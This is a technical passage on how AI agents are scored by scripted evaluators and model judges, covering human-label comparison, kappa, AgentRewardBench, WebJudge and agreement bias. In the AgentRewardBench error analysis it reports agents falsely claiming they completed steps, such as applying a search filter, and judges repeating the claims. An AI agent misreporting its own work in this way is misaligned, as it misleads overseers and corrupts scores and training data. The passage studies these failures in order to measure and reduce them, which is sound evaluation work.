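Asking a question and its opposite, as EvalMuse-40K does, exposes a judge that answers "yes" to everything. Shown a turquoise shirt, such a judge would contradict itself by answering "yes" to both "Is this shirt green?" and "Is this shirt a colour other than green?" The method doesn't expose a judge that consistently mistakes turquoise for green, because its two answers are consistent with each other even though both are wrong.

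That question also uses negation. Qwen2-VL-72B correctly answered 92.2% of Zhang and colleagues' original questions and 72.7% of the negated ones. A judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would get both questions right only 67% of the time. Many of the contradictions would come from the word "other" or "not" and would not be evidence about the shirt.

TIFA pairs questions in a better way. For each detail, it asks one question that should get a "yes", such as "Are there three dogs?", and one multiple-choice question, such as "How many dogs are there?" with the options 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the shirt, the second question could be "Is this shirt green, turquoise, blue or grey?" This question needs no negation, and naming turquoise gives the judge a chance to correct itself.

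Lu and colleagues found that models did markedly better on a group of related questions when they answered them jointly, because the answers have to fit together. But an evaluator that wants to use agreement between two answers as a check should ask the questions in separate calls. Otherwise the model may adjust the second answer to match the first.

Control images, which are pictures with known answers, can also catch consistent mistakes about colour. Before using a question in the benchmark, the annotator asks the judge that question about each control image. For "Is this shirt green?", the controls would include green shirts in several shades, and turquoise, olive and navy shirts photographed in the same style. If the judge answers "yes" for the turquoise shirts, the question needs a different judge, a second question or a human check.

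Alhamoud and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in one object, such as an armadillo with and without a cactus beside it, and used an object detector to check that the cactus was present in one and absent from the other. The rest of the scene is similar, so a judge that gives the same answer to a question about the cactus for both images isn't responding to the cactus. An annotator could test a judge on colour in the same way by recolouring one product photograph.

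The choice of controls affects the result as much as their number. InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the random absent objects in POPE and 45% of the adversarial ones. An annotator who tested the question about green shirts only on red and white shirts could similarly underestimate the error rate. The best controls are wrong items that agents have actually chosen in earlier runs. People can also alter images to mislead vision-language models, and ordinary controls don't test for that.

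## How a judge is tested against human labels

Control images test a judge on pictures that someone chose in advance. To find out how often a judge is right about real attempts, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of those attempts. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Draw a sample of trajectories from the agents and tasks that the judge will score.
2. Have several people label each trajectory as a success or a failure, without showing them the judge's verdicts.
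3. Measure how often the people agree with each other.
4. Settle their disagreements by vote or discussion, so that each trajectory has one reference label.
5. Run the judge on the same trajectories and compare its verdicts with the reference labels.

The people label without seeing the judge's output because its written reasons could persuade them. The third step checks how well defined the task is. If two careful people often disagree about what counts as a success, a judge that disagrees with one of them hasn't clearly made an error.

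### A worked example with 100 trajectories

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *MM-ToolSandBox* for a benchmark of 258 tasks in which a simulated user sends an agent images and the agent acts on them with software tools. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, receives the whole conversation, the agent's tool calls and the images. It passes an attempt only if the attempt meets five criteria, such as completing the task and reading the images correctly. This judge evaluates much more than eval_vqa does, but the arithmetic for testing it is the same.

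Three experts labelled all 100 trajectories in the sample, 20 from each of five agents. They saw exactly the same information as the judge, so differences in evidence could not explain any disagreement between them and the judge.

Pairs of experts agreed 89.3% of the time on average, which means all three were unanimous on 84 trajectories and split two to one on 16. The majority vote became the reference label.

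| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passed | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| People failed | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- **Agreement**, or accuracy, is the share of trajectories on which the judge matches the people: (32 + 54) / 100 = 86%.
- **Precision** is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed: 32 / 34 ≈ 94%.
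- **Recall**, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of true successes that the judge passed: 32 / 44 ≈ 73%.
- **The true negative rate** (TNR) is the share of true failures that the judge failed: 54 / 56 ≈ 96%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement left after subtracting what chance would produce.

For kappa, let pₒ be the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if the judge handed out its passes at random. Then

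κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here the people passed 44% and the judge 34%, so pₑ = 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.66 ≈ 0.52 and κ ≈ 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The average kappa between two of the experts was 0.78, which Ma and colleagues treat as a ceiling for the judge. The comparison flatters the judge slightly, because they compared it with the majority, and a majority makes fewer slips than one person does. The average expert differed from the majority on about 5 of the 100 trajectories, and the judge on 14. (The expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so this second comparison favours the people.)

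They also tried three other models as the judge. The precision, recall and true negative rates below follow from their published error rates.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 94% | 73% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 80% | 93% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 93% | 59% | 96% |

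Qwen has the highest agreement and kappa, but it wrongly passed 10 trajectories. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because it wrongly passed only 2. For estimating an agent's success rate, Gemini would have been the best of the four on this sample. It passed 46 trajectories, close to the 44 that people passed, because its 9 false passes and 7 false fails nearly cancelled out. Someone choosing trajectories for training would still prefer Claude, since each false pass adds a bad example to the training data even if a false fail offsets it in the total.

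Overall agreement can also hide a judge's bias toward agents built on its own model family. When three of these models rescored all the agents in the benchmark, the Qwen judge gave agents built on Qwen models an average of 6.8 points more than the Gemini judge did. For the other agents, the difference was 1.3 points. The ranking of the agents barely changed between judges.

Three runs of the Claude judge on the same trajectories gave scores within two points of each other. This consistency doesn't mean the scores are accurate, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

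### When one outcome is much more common

Ma and colleagues use a second judge to check whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. One person labelled the same 100 trajectories for plausibility and found that the simulated user misbehaved in only 10.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person failed | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The judge agreed with the person on 77% of the 100 trajectories, but a program that passed every trajectory would have agreed on 90%. The judge missed 6 of the 10 real failures, and 17 of the 21 trajectories it rejected were fine. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.73, so kappa is only 0.14.

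This weakens one of the checks in the paper. To show that bad user behaviour did not distort the results, the researchers removed every scenario in which this judge had rejected the user, and found that the agents' ranking stayed the same. If the judge performed as it did on the sample, the user had behaved acceptably in most of the scenarios they removed, and more than half of the scenarios with bad user behaviour remained.

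The problem shows up in kappa, but kappa also depends on the mix of successes and failures. The Claude judge in the first table has a recall of 73% and a true negative rate of 96%. If those rates stayed the same on a sample in which 90 of 100 attempts succeed, agreement would fall to 75% and kappa to 0.33. Comparing kappas from samples with different success rates can therefore be misleading.

Precision changes with the mix too. If s is the agent's true success rate, then, as Andrade and colleagues point out,

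precision = TPR × s / (TPR × s + (1 − TNR)(1 − s))

With the Claude judge's rates, precision is 94% when 44% of the attempts succeed and 69% when 10% do. Precision falls because a weaker agent produces more failures that the judge can pass by mistake and fewer successes that it can pass correctly. Recall and the true negative rate don't depend directly on the success rate, so they carry over better to new samples, though they can still change if the new attempts are harder to judge.

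Weak agents can also make a judge look good by failing in obvious ways. In some of the recorded VisualWebArena attempts, agents repeatedly clicked on dropdown menus because a software fault kept them from selecting options. Andrade and colleagues warn that such attempts inflate a judge's results because they are easy to recognise as failures.

### How many labels are enough

A rate measured on a sample is uncertain, and a common way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate r on n trajectories, it is

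(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the Claude judge's agreement of 86 out of 100, the interval runs from 78% to 91%. Its recall comes from only the 44 successes, so that interval is wider, from 58% to 84%. For the true negative rate it is 88% to 99%.

Smaller checks measure agreement imprecisely. If a judge matches a person's label on 21 of 30 trajectories, the agreement rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 83%. The judge could be quite good or barely better than a coin toss. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels.

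What 70% agreement means also depends on how many levels the scale has. In *Mobile-R1*, Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent with rewards from GPT-4o, which rated whole trajectories on a five-level rubric. If people and a judge both used five levels equally often, chance agreement would be 20%, and 70% exact matches would give a kappa of about 0.63, compared with 0.4 for two equally common labels. But exact matching treats an error of one level the same as an error of four, and the larger error does more harm in a training reward.

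These intervals assume independent trajectories. If four agents attempt the same task and its wording is ambiguous, the judge may make the same error on all four. In that case, 100 attempts at 25 tasks provide less information about the judge than 100 attempts at 100 tasks.

### AgentRewardBench

The largest test of this kind on web agents comes from Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*. They collected 1,302 trajectories on 351 tasks from five benchmarks:

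- 100 tasks each from WebArena and VisualWebArena;
- 18 from WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow's office software, and 100 from WorkArena++, a harder version;
- 33 from AssistantBench, where the agent searches the live web.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama processes only text, so it did not attempt the VisualWebArena tasks.

Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the trajectories. They reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. They discussed ambiguous cases until they had a clear label.

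A second annotator labelled GPT-4o's attempts at WebArena tasks and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time. If each annotator marked about 42% of the attempts as successful, the same share as in the final labels, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Both figures cover only one agent on mostly text-based tasks. Annotators may agree less often on VisualWebArena, where they have to decide whether a product looks right.

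Lù and colleagues then tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the trajectories. Three followed earlier designs, including one by Pan and colleagues. The other nine used a simpler design and received the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page. The page was either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which gives tools such as screen readers a text outline of the page. The table compares some of the judges with the benchmarks' own scripted evaluators.

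| Scorer | Precision, all tasks | Recall, all tasks | Precision, VisualWebArena | Recall, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evaluators | 83.8% | 55.9% | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, text outline | 69.8% | 83.1% | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 60.7% | 82.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text outline | 64.3% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 88.6% |
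| Llama 3.3, text outline | 67.7% | 79.0% | 59.6% | 74.7% |

None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than three in ten of the attempts each one passed were failures. The highest precision on VisualWebArena was 64.8%. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and Andrade and colleagues got higher precision from newer models on the same trajectories.

The scripted evaluators made the opposite error. Most of the attempts they passed had succeeded, but they rejected more than 40% of all successful attempts. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence ending in "Acadia National Park" failed because the evaluator accepted only those three words.

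#### What the judges relied on

Llama 3.3 received no images, yet its precision on VisualWebArena was within about five points of the best judge's. A text outline can contain product names and descriptions, which are enough to judge some of the tasks. But the judges also had the agent's own account of what it had seen. Lù and colleagues varied what GPT-4o mini received about the final page, and the results suggest that the judges relied heavily on the agent's account.

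| What the judge received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and text outline | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Text outline only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge was less precise with both views of the final page than with the screenshot alone, which the researchers attributed to the extra information distracting it. A gap of 2.4 points in one small model is weak evidence for that explanation. The last row, where the judge had no view of the page, is more informative. Precision there was less than four points below the judge's best, so the judge can't be getting much out of the page.

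Lù and colleagues also examined individual errors of a GPT-4o judge and describe four kinds:

- **The agent misread the page, and the judge believed it.** Asked to open the product in the second row and second column, an agent opened the second item in the first row. It wrote that this was the right position, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed.
- **The agent claimed a success it hadn't achieved.** After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent stated that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.
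- **The judge overlooked part of the instruction.** The task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal and put it in the cart without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it.
- **The judge misunderstood the agent's last action.** An agent found the driving time that the user had asked for, but then reported the task as impossible. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and passed the attempt.

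In all four cases the judge approved a failed attempt, which is agreement bias. An evaluator built on eval_vqa doesn't use the agent's claims, and it would avoid the cereal error if it opened the latest order.

The judges did even worse on side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user asked for one. The published figures imply that only 72 of the 1,106 trajectories had side effects, so a judge that flagged every trajectory would have a precision of 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge with the text outline reached 7.7%. It caught 92% of the side effects, but it also flagged most of the trajectories that had none.

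### Repairing VisualWebArena's evaluators

The VisualWebArena results are detailed enough to recover the counts behind the percentages. Three agents each attempted 92 test tasks, producing 276 trajectories.

| | Evaluator passed | Evaluator failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passed | 46 | 33 | 79 |
| People failed | 8 | 189 | 197 |
| Total | 54 | 222 | 276 |

The evaluators agreed with people on 85% of the trajectories. The GPT-4o judge with the text outline agreed on about 82%, with 40 false passes and 11 false fails. GPT-4o had the higher F1 score, at 72.7 compared with 69.2 for the evaluators. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it doesn't count correctly rejected failures. These make up most of this sample, and the evaluators correctly rejected more failures than GPT-4o did.

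After Andrade and colleagues repaired the evaluators, false passes on these trajectories fell from 8 to 0 and false fails from 33 to about 6. That gives 100% precision, 92% recall and 98% agreement.

They aimed to fix only faults that could be repaired without subjective judgement. They corrected wrong expected answers, evaluators that rewarded failures, and code that mishandled some punctuation, number formats, special characters and time zones. They also rewrote the prompts for the language model behind fuzzy_match. Where an evaluator required something the instruction left out, such as submitting the changes to a listing, they added it to the instruction.

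The better results on these 276 trajectories must have come from changes to the evaluators and the expected results, because the agents had already finished the trajectories under the old instructions. New runs also benefit from the clearer instructions and from other repairs to the benchmark's software. With all the changes, the group's own basic agent scored 47%, up from 41%.

Of the faults the group describes, only the false passes that stray thumbnails caused on the navigation tasks directly involve eval_vqa's model. The group does not describe any change to the questions BLIP-2 answers or to how the code matches its replies.

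The repaired evaluators' precision of 100% comes from a sample with 197 failures. They passed none of these, but their true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 2%. The agents were also fairly weak by current standards, and better ones might fail in ways that these evaluators don't catch.

### Correcting a score for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, they can be used to estimate an agent's true success rate p from its score q. The score is made up of the successes that the judge recognised and the failures that it passed:

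q = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the judge passes successes at a much higher rate than failures, so that the denominator is well above zero.

The original VisualWebArena evaluators had a recall of 0.582 and a true negative rate of 0.959, so the formula's denominator is 0.541. They passed 19.6% of the 276 trajectories, which the formula corrects to 28.6%. This must match the share that people passed, because the error rates came from the same trajectories.

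The result is much worse for individual agents. The table also includes corrected results for the GPT-4o judge, calculated using that judge's own pooled error rates.

| Agent | Scripted score | Corrected | GPT-4o judge's score | Corrected | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.9% | 37% | 34.8% | 22% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.4% | 25% | 47.8% | 42% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 17.4% | 25% | 34.8% | 22% | 21.7% |

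The correction moves Claude's scripted score from about 4 points too low to about 8 points too high. It also raises GPT-4o's score, which is still 11 points too low.

The formula fails here because the evaluators' recall differed between agents. People passed 33 of GPT-4o's 92 attempts and the evaluators passed 16, so recall for GPT-4o was at most 48%. For Claude, people passed 26 attempts and the evaluators passed 22. There were 8 false passes across all three agents, so at least 14 of the 22 were correct, and recall was at least 54%. The pooled recall of 58% is too high for GPT-4o, so the correction adds too little. If the rate of false passes was the same for every agent, recall was about 74% for Claude, 65% for Qwen and 41% for GPT-4o.

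A judge's error rate can differ between agents because they phrase their answers differently or stop on different pages. With only 20 to 33 successes per agent, some of the difference could also be chance.

Lù and colleagues include tables meant to break down the judges' results by agent, but the tables for Qwen and Llama repeat the pooled figures. They also list VisualWebArena results for Llama, which did not attempt those tasks. Anyone who wants error rates for one agent has to compute them from the released labels.

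The correction also can't fix a wrong ranking. It applies the same increasing function to every agent's score, so the agent with the higher score still gets the higher estimate. The scripted evaluators put Claude 6.5 points ahead of GPT-4o, while people put GPT-4o 7.6 points ahead. The correction makes this error larger by widening Claude's lead to 12 points.

The correction divides by 0.541, which multiplies any error in q by about 1.85. Claude's score of 23.9% on 92 tasks has a margin of roughly 9 points either way, and the correction widens it to 16 points, even if the error rates are exactly right.

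The judges' error rates are also estimates. Claude 4.5 Opus, the strongest agent on MM-ToolSandBox, scored 48.8% with the Claude judge, 53.5% with the Gemini judge and 58.5% with the Qwen judge. Correcting each score with that judge's error rates gives 65%, 55% and 54%, although the three results should be roughly the same. They are about as far apart as the raw scores, which isn't surprising because each judge's recall is estimated from 44 successes.

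The formula can still show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low. Ma and colleagues treat their Claude judge's scores as a lower bound on true performance because the judge misses successes more often than it wrongly passes failures. With their error rates, this holds only for agents whose true success rate is above about 12%. Below that, there are so many failures that false passes outnumber missed successes. The weakest agent in their benchmark scored 11.6%, which is close to this threshold.

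A safer approach is to label some of each agent's own attempts. Let hᵢ be the human label and jᵢ the judge's verdict, both 0 or 1, on m attempts chosen at random from that agent's run. Then the estimate is

p = q + (1/m) Σᵢ (hᵢ − jᵢ)

Suppose an agent scores 17% under the judge, and people label 30 of its attempts. If people pass 11 of the 30 and the judge passed 5, the corrected estimate is 17% + (11 − 5)/30 = 37%. This method doesn't assume that the judge treats all agents alike, so it can change their ranking. It needs new labels for every agent, though, and with only 30 labels the estimate is still rough.

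### Human checks of eval_vqa alone

None of these studies gives an error rate for eval_vqa alone. Where Koh and colleagues define the function, they don't report how often it agrees with people. The 85.2% precision and 58.2% recall, like the figures for the repaired evaluators, cover all of VisualWebArena's scripted checks together, including those on text and web addresses.

The counts only loosely limit how many errors eval_vqa could have caused. The whole sample had 8 false passes, so eval_vqa caused at most 8. It could have caused none of the 33 false fails or many of them, although most of the repairs that Andrade and colleagues describe concern text, annotations and page checks.

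Researchers could use the released data to compute results for the image tasks separately. Lù and colleagues grouped the VisualWebArena tasks by website and type of check, one of which is querying an image, and took up to nine tasks from each combination. With four websites and three agents, that gives at most 108 image-task trajectories. This sampling also gives extra weight to the rarer types of check, so the published 85.2% and 58.2% may not reflect the error rates on the full 910 tasks.

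Even a separate figure for the image tasks would mix up several sources of error. If an agent wrongly passed after buying a turquoise hoodie, BLIP-2 may have misjudged the colour, the evaluator may have sent it the wrong picture, or the annotator's question may have been too lenient. To separate these errors, people can label each attempt twice. First they answer BLIP-2's question about the exact image the evaluator sent, without seeing BLIP-2's reply. Then they decide whether the whole attempt succeeded. If BLIP-2's answer differs from the person's, the vision model made an error. If the two answers agree but the attempt's score is still wrong, the error came from the choice of image, the question, the matching or a missing check.

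The images should come from items that agents chose, since those are harder to judge than random ones. If BLIP-2 correctly rejects about 95% of unsuitable items, around 75 photographs of them would be enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. If the rate were 81%, the agreement that TIFA found for BLIP-2 on generated pictures, the same precision would take about 240 photographs.

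## Large multimodal models as judges of whole trajectories

A large multimodal model can judge a whole attempt instead of answering one question about one picture. It receives the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and returns a verdict with reasons. The judge that Andrade and colleagues built for VisualWebArena works like this:

1. A program puts the task into a prompt, followed by each screenshot and the action the agent took there. It draws a numbered box around every element the agent could click, so that the judge can match an action such as "click [12]" to a place on the page.
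2. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and then choose "success", "partial success" or "failure".
3. The program converts "success" to 1 and the other two verdicts to 0.

The same prompt works for every task, so nobody has to write a question or choose an image. For the green hoodie task, this judge can check the garment, the colour, the price and the order in one call. It can also detect skipped steps that the final order doesn't show, such as a price comparison.

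The drawback is a vaguer criterion. If eval_vqa is used to check whether a shirt is green, anyone can verify the answer by looking at the picture. A trajectory judge has to infer what the task requires, and may interpret the same task differently for two agents. If it misses the price limit, no code will catch the mistake. It also has only the pages the agent visited, whereas a scripted evaluator can open the order page after the run.

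### Judging from the last screenshot

Many later judges follow a design that Pan, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024). Their judge, built on GPT-4V, receives the task, the list of actions, the agent's reply and a single screenshot of the final page.

Andrade and colleagues reprint a version of the prompt, which covers three kinds of task. If the user wants information, the reply has to contain it, and the agent must have done enough to find it. For example, an agent asked for a shop's most-searched items should have sorted the items by number of searches. For the other two kinds, reaching a page and changing something on it, the judge should ignore the reply and base its verdict on the agent's actions and the final page.

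A single screenshot takes little compute to process, but it may not show a filter that the agent set ten steps earlier. In WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, the judge instead receives the screenshots from the whole run and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions.

### WebJudge

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed WebJudge to keep the important intermediate screenshots without sending all of them to the model at once. It has three steps:

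1. The model lists the key points of the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The program keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and all the actions, and decides between success and failure.

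WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because agents often include claims in it about things they never found. Such claims were a main cause of false passes by WebVoyager's judge.

To test the judges, Xue and colleagues ran six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels, averaged over the agents it could evaluate.

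| Judge | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The difference was larger for OpenAI's Operator, an agent whose attempts often ran to more than 100 screenshots. When both used GPT-4o, Pan and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 71.7% of Operator's attempts, and WebJudge agreed on 81.8%. The two older judges agreed with people less often as the attempts grew longer.

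WebJudge calls a model for every screenshot, which is expensive on long attempts. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model to do the second step, leaving only two calls to a large model per attempt. This version, WebJudge-7B, agreed with people 87.0% of the time. Its training data came from three of the six agents, and it still agreed with people about 86% of the time on the other three.

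WebJudge was also run on AgentRewardBench's 276 VisualWebArena attempts, of which people had judged 79 successful. The counts can be calculated from the published precision and success rates.

| Judge | Attempts passed | Correct passes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 86 | 60 | 70% | 76% |
| WebJudge-7B | 69 | 46 | 67% | 58% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 55 | 41 | 75% | 52% |

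The o4-mini version was the most precise, but it missed almost half of the successes. Despite their faults, the benchmark's original scripted evaluators had higher precision (85%) and recall (58%). WebJudge is more useful where no such scripts exist. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which trains agents on a large and varied set of tasks, compared WebJudge with another judge on 500 tasks and chose WebJudge's design for its training rewards.

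### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues named the problem of over-lenient judges "agreement bias" and studied it on about 1,300 attempts from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They tested 14 model set-ups from four developers, which they count as more than 13 model families. They took the reference labels from the benchmarks' scripts, including the repaired ones for VisualWebArena, because labelling so many attempts by hand would have cost too much.

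The table shows results for VisualWebArena. The last column, bias, is the average of the judge's score minus the reference score, which measures how far the judge overestimated the agent's success rate.

| Judge | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 28% | +38 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 31% | +35 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 42% | +24 points |
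| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 47% | +26 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 52% | +22 points |
| o4-mini | 89% | 59% | +17 points |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 71% | +8 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more than half of the failed attempts, so its 90% recall would be misleading if reported alone. GPT-5 approved 29% of the failed attempts, and its bias is small partly because its false passes and false fails offset each other.

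The judges' written reasons didn't prevent these errors, because the models produced arguments for their wrong verdicts too. In one case, a judge accepted an answer that appeared nowhere in the agent's trajectory. This judge had not received the agent's reasoning, so reliance on the agent's account can't be the only cause of these errors.

Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes. Models may fail to use relevant knowledge when a prompt presents the information in an unfamiliar way, and training on human ratings may teach them to give answers that raters like, even when those answers are less accurate. The experiments don't test either explanation directly.

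#### Stronger agents are harder to judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63% of the failures of two weaker agents, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but only 47% of those of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because stronger agents fail in less obvious ways, which would also explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised 42% of the GPT-4o agent's failures but only 28% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's. That is a simpler explanation than Gemini 2.5 Flash being biased towards its own kind of mistake.

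The length of an attempt can mislead in the same way. On average, three judges recognised 40% of failures in attempts of up to five steps and 65% in those of more than 20. Long attempts in this sample usually came from agents that had lost their way, which is easy to recognise. The results for Operator suggest that failure could be much harder to recognise in a long attempt by a competent agent.

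#### Why two verdicts are worse than three

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged VisualWebArena trajectories, removing the "partial success" option lowered the share of failures it recognized from 47% to 36%, while the share of successes it recognized stayed at 90%. If an agent has found the right hoodie but not bought it, for example, a judge with only two options tends to choose "success", whereas one with three can choose "partial success", which the program converts to 0.

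Scoring on more than three levels made no meaningful difference. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including numerical scales, lists of true-or-false statements, reordered criteria and an "uncertain" option. The verdicts stayed near the favourable end of the scale, and the models hardly ever chose "uncertain".

Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem either. When the judge rated its confidence in an attempt's success from 1 to 10, about three quarters of the ratings were at the very top of the scale, and no pass mark can separate good attempts from bad ones with the same rating. The researchers fitted a correction to 605 labelled attempts, but this only raised the share of failures the judge recognised from 37% to 40%.

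#### Why majority voting did not help

The majority of eight verdicts per attempt was hardly better than a single verdict. Voting helps only if the judge is more likely to be right than wrong about that attempt. If each verdict on a failed attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 84% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. On VisualWebArena's failed attempts, verdicts were right 48% of the time on average.

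The votes do contain some information. When the researchers replaced the majority rule with a fitted threshold on the share of "success" verdicts among the eight, recognition of failures rose from 41% to 68%, but recognition of successes fell from 92% to 77%. Fitting the threshold also required the 605 labelled attempts, and a new benchmark lacks such labels.

Requiring all verdicts to agree is a simpler way to be strict. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this rule in ZeroGUI, a system for training desktop agents. Like a majority vote, the rule can't remove errors that the judge repeats every time, and it rejects any good attempt that gets even one failing verdict.

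### Self-grounded verification

The same models that approved flawed attempts could often describe correctly how someone should do the task. Andrade and colleagues used this in a method they call self-grounded verification, which takes two calls:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but none of the agent's later work. It describes how people usually accomplish tasks of this kind.
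2. The model receives its description together with the full trajectory, and gives a verdict.

If q is the task, s₀ the first screenshot and τ the trajectory, the model first generates a description k and then a verdict r:

k ~ P(k | q, s₀),  r ~ P(r | q, τ, k)

For the task "buy the cheapest phone case", the description would probably mention sorting by price. In the second call, the model can compare this description with the agent's actions and detect that the agent never sorted anything.

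The separation matters more than the description itself. The table shows variations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on VisualWebArena.

| Method | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 90% | 47% |
| Description and verdict in one call | 90% | 49% |
| Two calls with nearly the same prompt | 85% | 67% |
| Two calls with a dedicated first prompt | 84% | 71% |
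| Descriptions from three different models | 82% | 76% |

In a single call, the model tends to produce a description that fits what the agent did. Giving the ordinary judge a web-search tool didn't help, which suggests that it already had the necessary knowledge. With GPT-5, the two-step method raised the share of failures recognized from 71% to 81% but lowered the share of successes recognized from 83% to 81%.

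The two-step judge's recall is lower partly because it applies a stricter standard than VisualWebArena's scripts. It rejects an agent that buys the cheapest item without comparing prices. The scripts pass that attempt, so the rejection counts against the judge's recall. The rejection is an error if a researcher wants to know whether the agent bought the right item, but it is probably correct for choosing training examples.

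### What the judge should receive

Showing a judge more of the attempt doesn't always make it more accurate. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks where an agent has to find evidence on live English and Korean websites. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, first writes a list of the visible text and relevant visual details in each screenshot. It then compares the list with the agent's claims and with requirements that people wrote for the task, and decides whether the evidence supports them.

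The researchers kept the judge model and the attempts the same and changed only the input. The table shows agreement with human labels.

| Input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence from the screenshots | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
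| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The written evidence was better than the full set of screenshots for attempts of every length, even short ones, where the model had fewer screenshots to search. But the researchers had shrunk the screenshots to fit them all in, and *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that shrinking can remove small details that decide the verdict. The test therefore doesn't show how well the model would judge from full-size screenshots.

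Written evidence can also omit the details a visual task depends on. A list that records "men's polo shirt, $18", for example, would not help a judge decide whether the shirt is green. In one case, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the written list omitted the relevant details, so the later steps could not confirm it. Most of the judge's disagreements with people were on visual tasks.

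The human-written requirements bring back some of the work that trajectory judges were supposed to save, but they make the criterion checkable again. Two annotators working independently wrote equivalent requirements for 48 of 50 tasks.

#### Recordings that lowered agreement

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) gave users the results of two agents on the same task and asked which was better. They then asked GPT-4o to make the same choice for 25 of the tasks. It matched the users' choices 79% of the time when given only the written traces, 68% when also given animated recordings of the browser, and 48% when given only the recordings.

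The drop from 79% to 68% amounts to two or three cases, so it could easily be due to chance. The users' choices were also an unstable reference. When new people judged the same pairs, their majority matched the original choices only 63% of the time, mostly because people disagreed about when to call a tie. The result for recordings alone is stronger evidence that GPT-4o got little useful information from them.

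#### Why the best input depends on the model and the task

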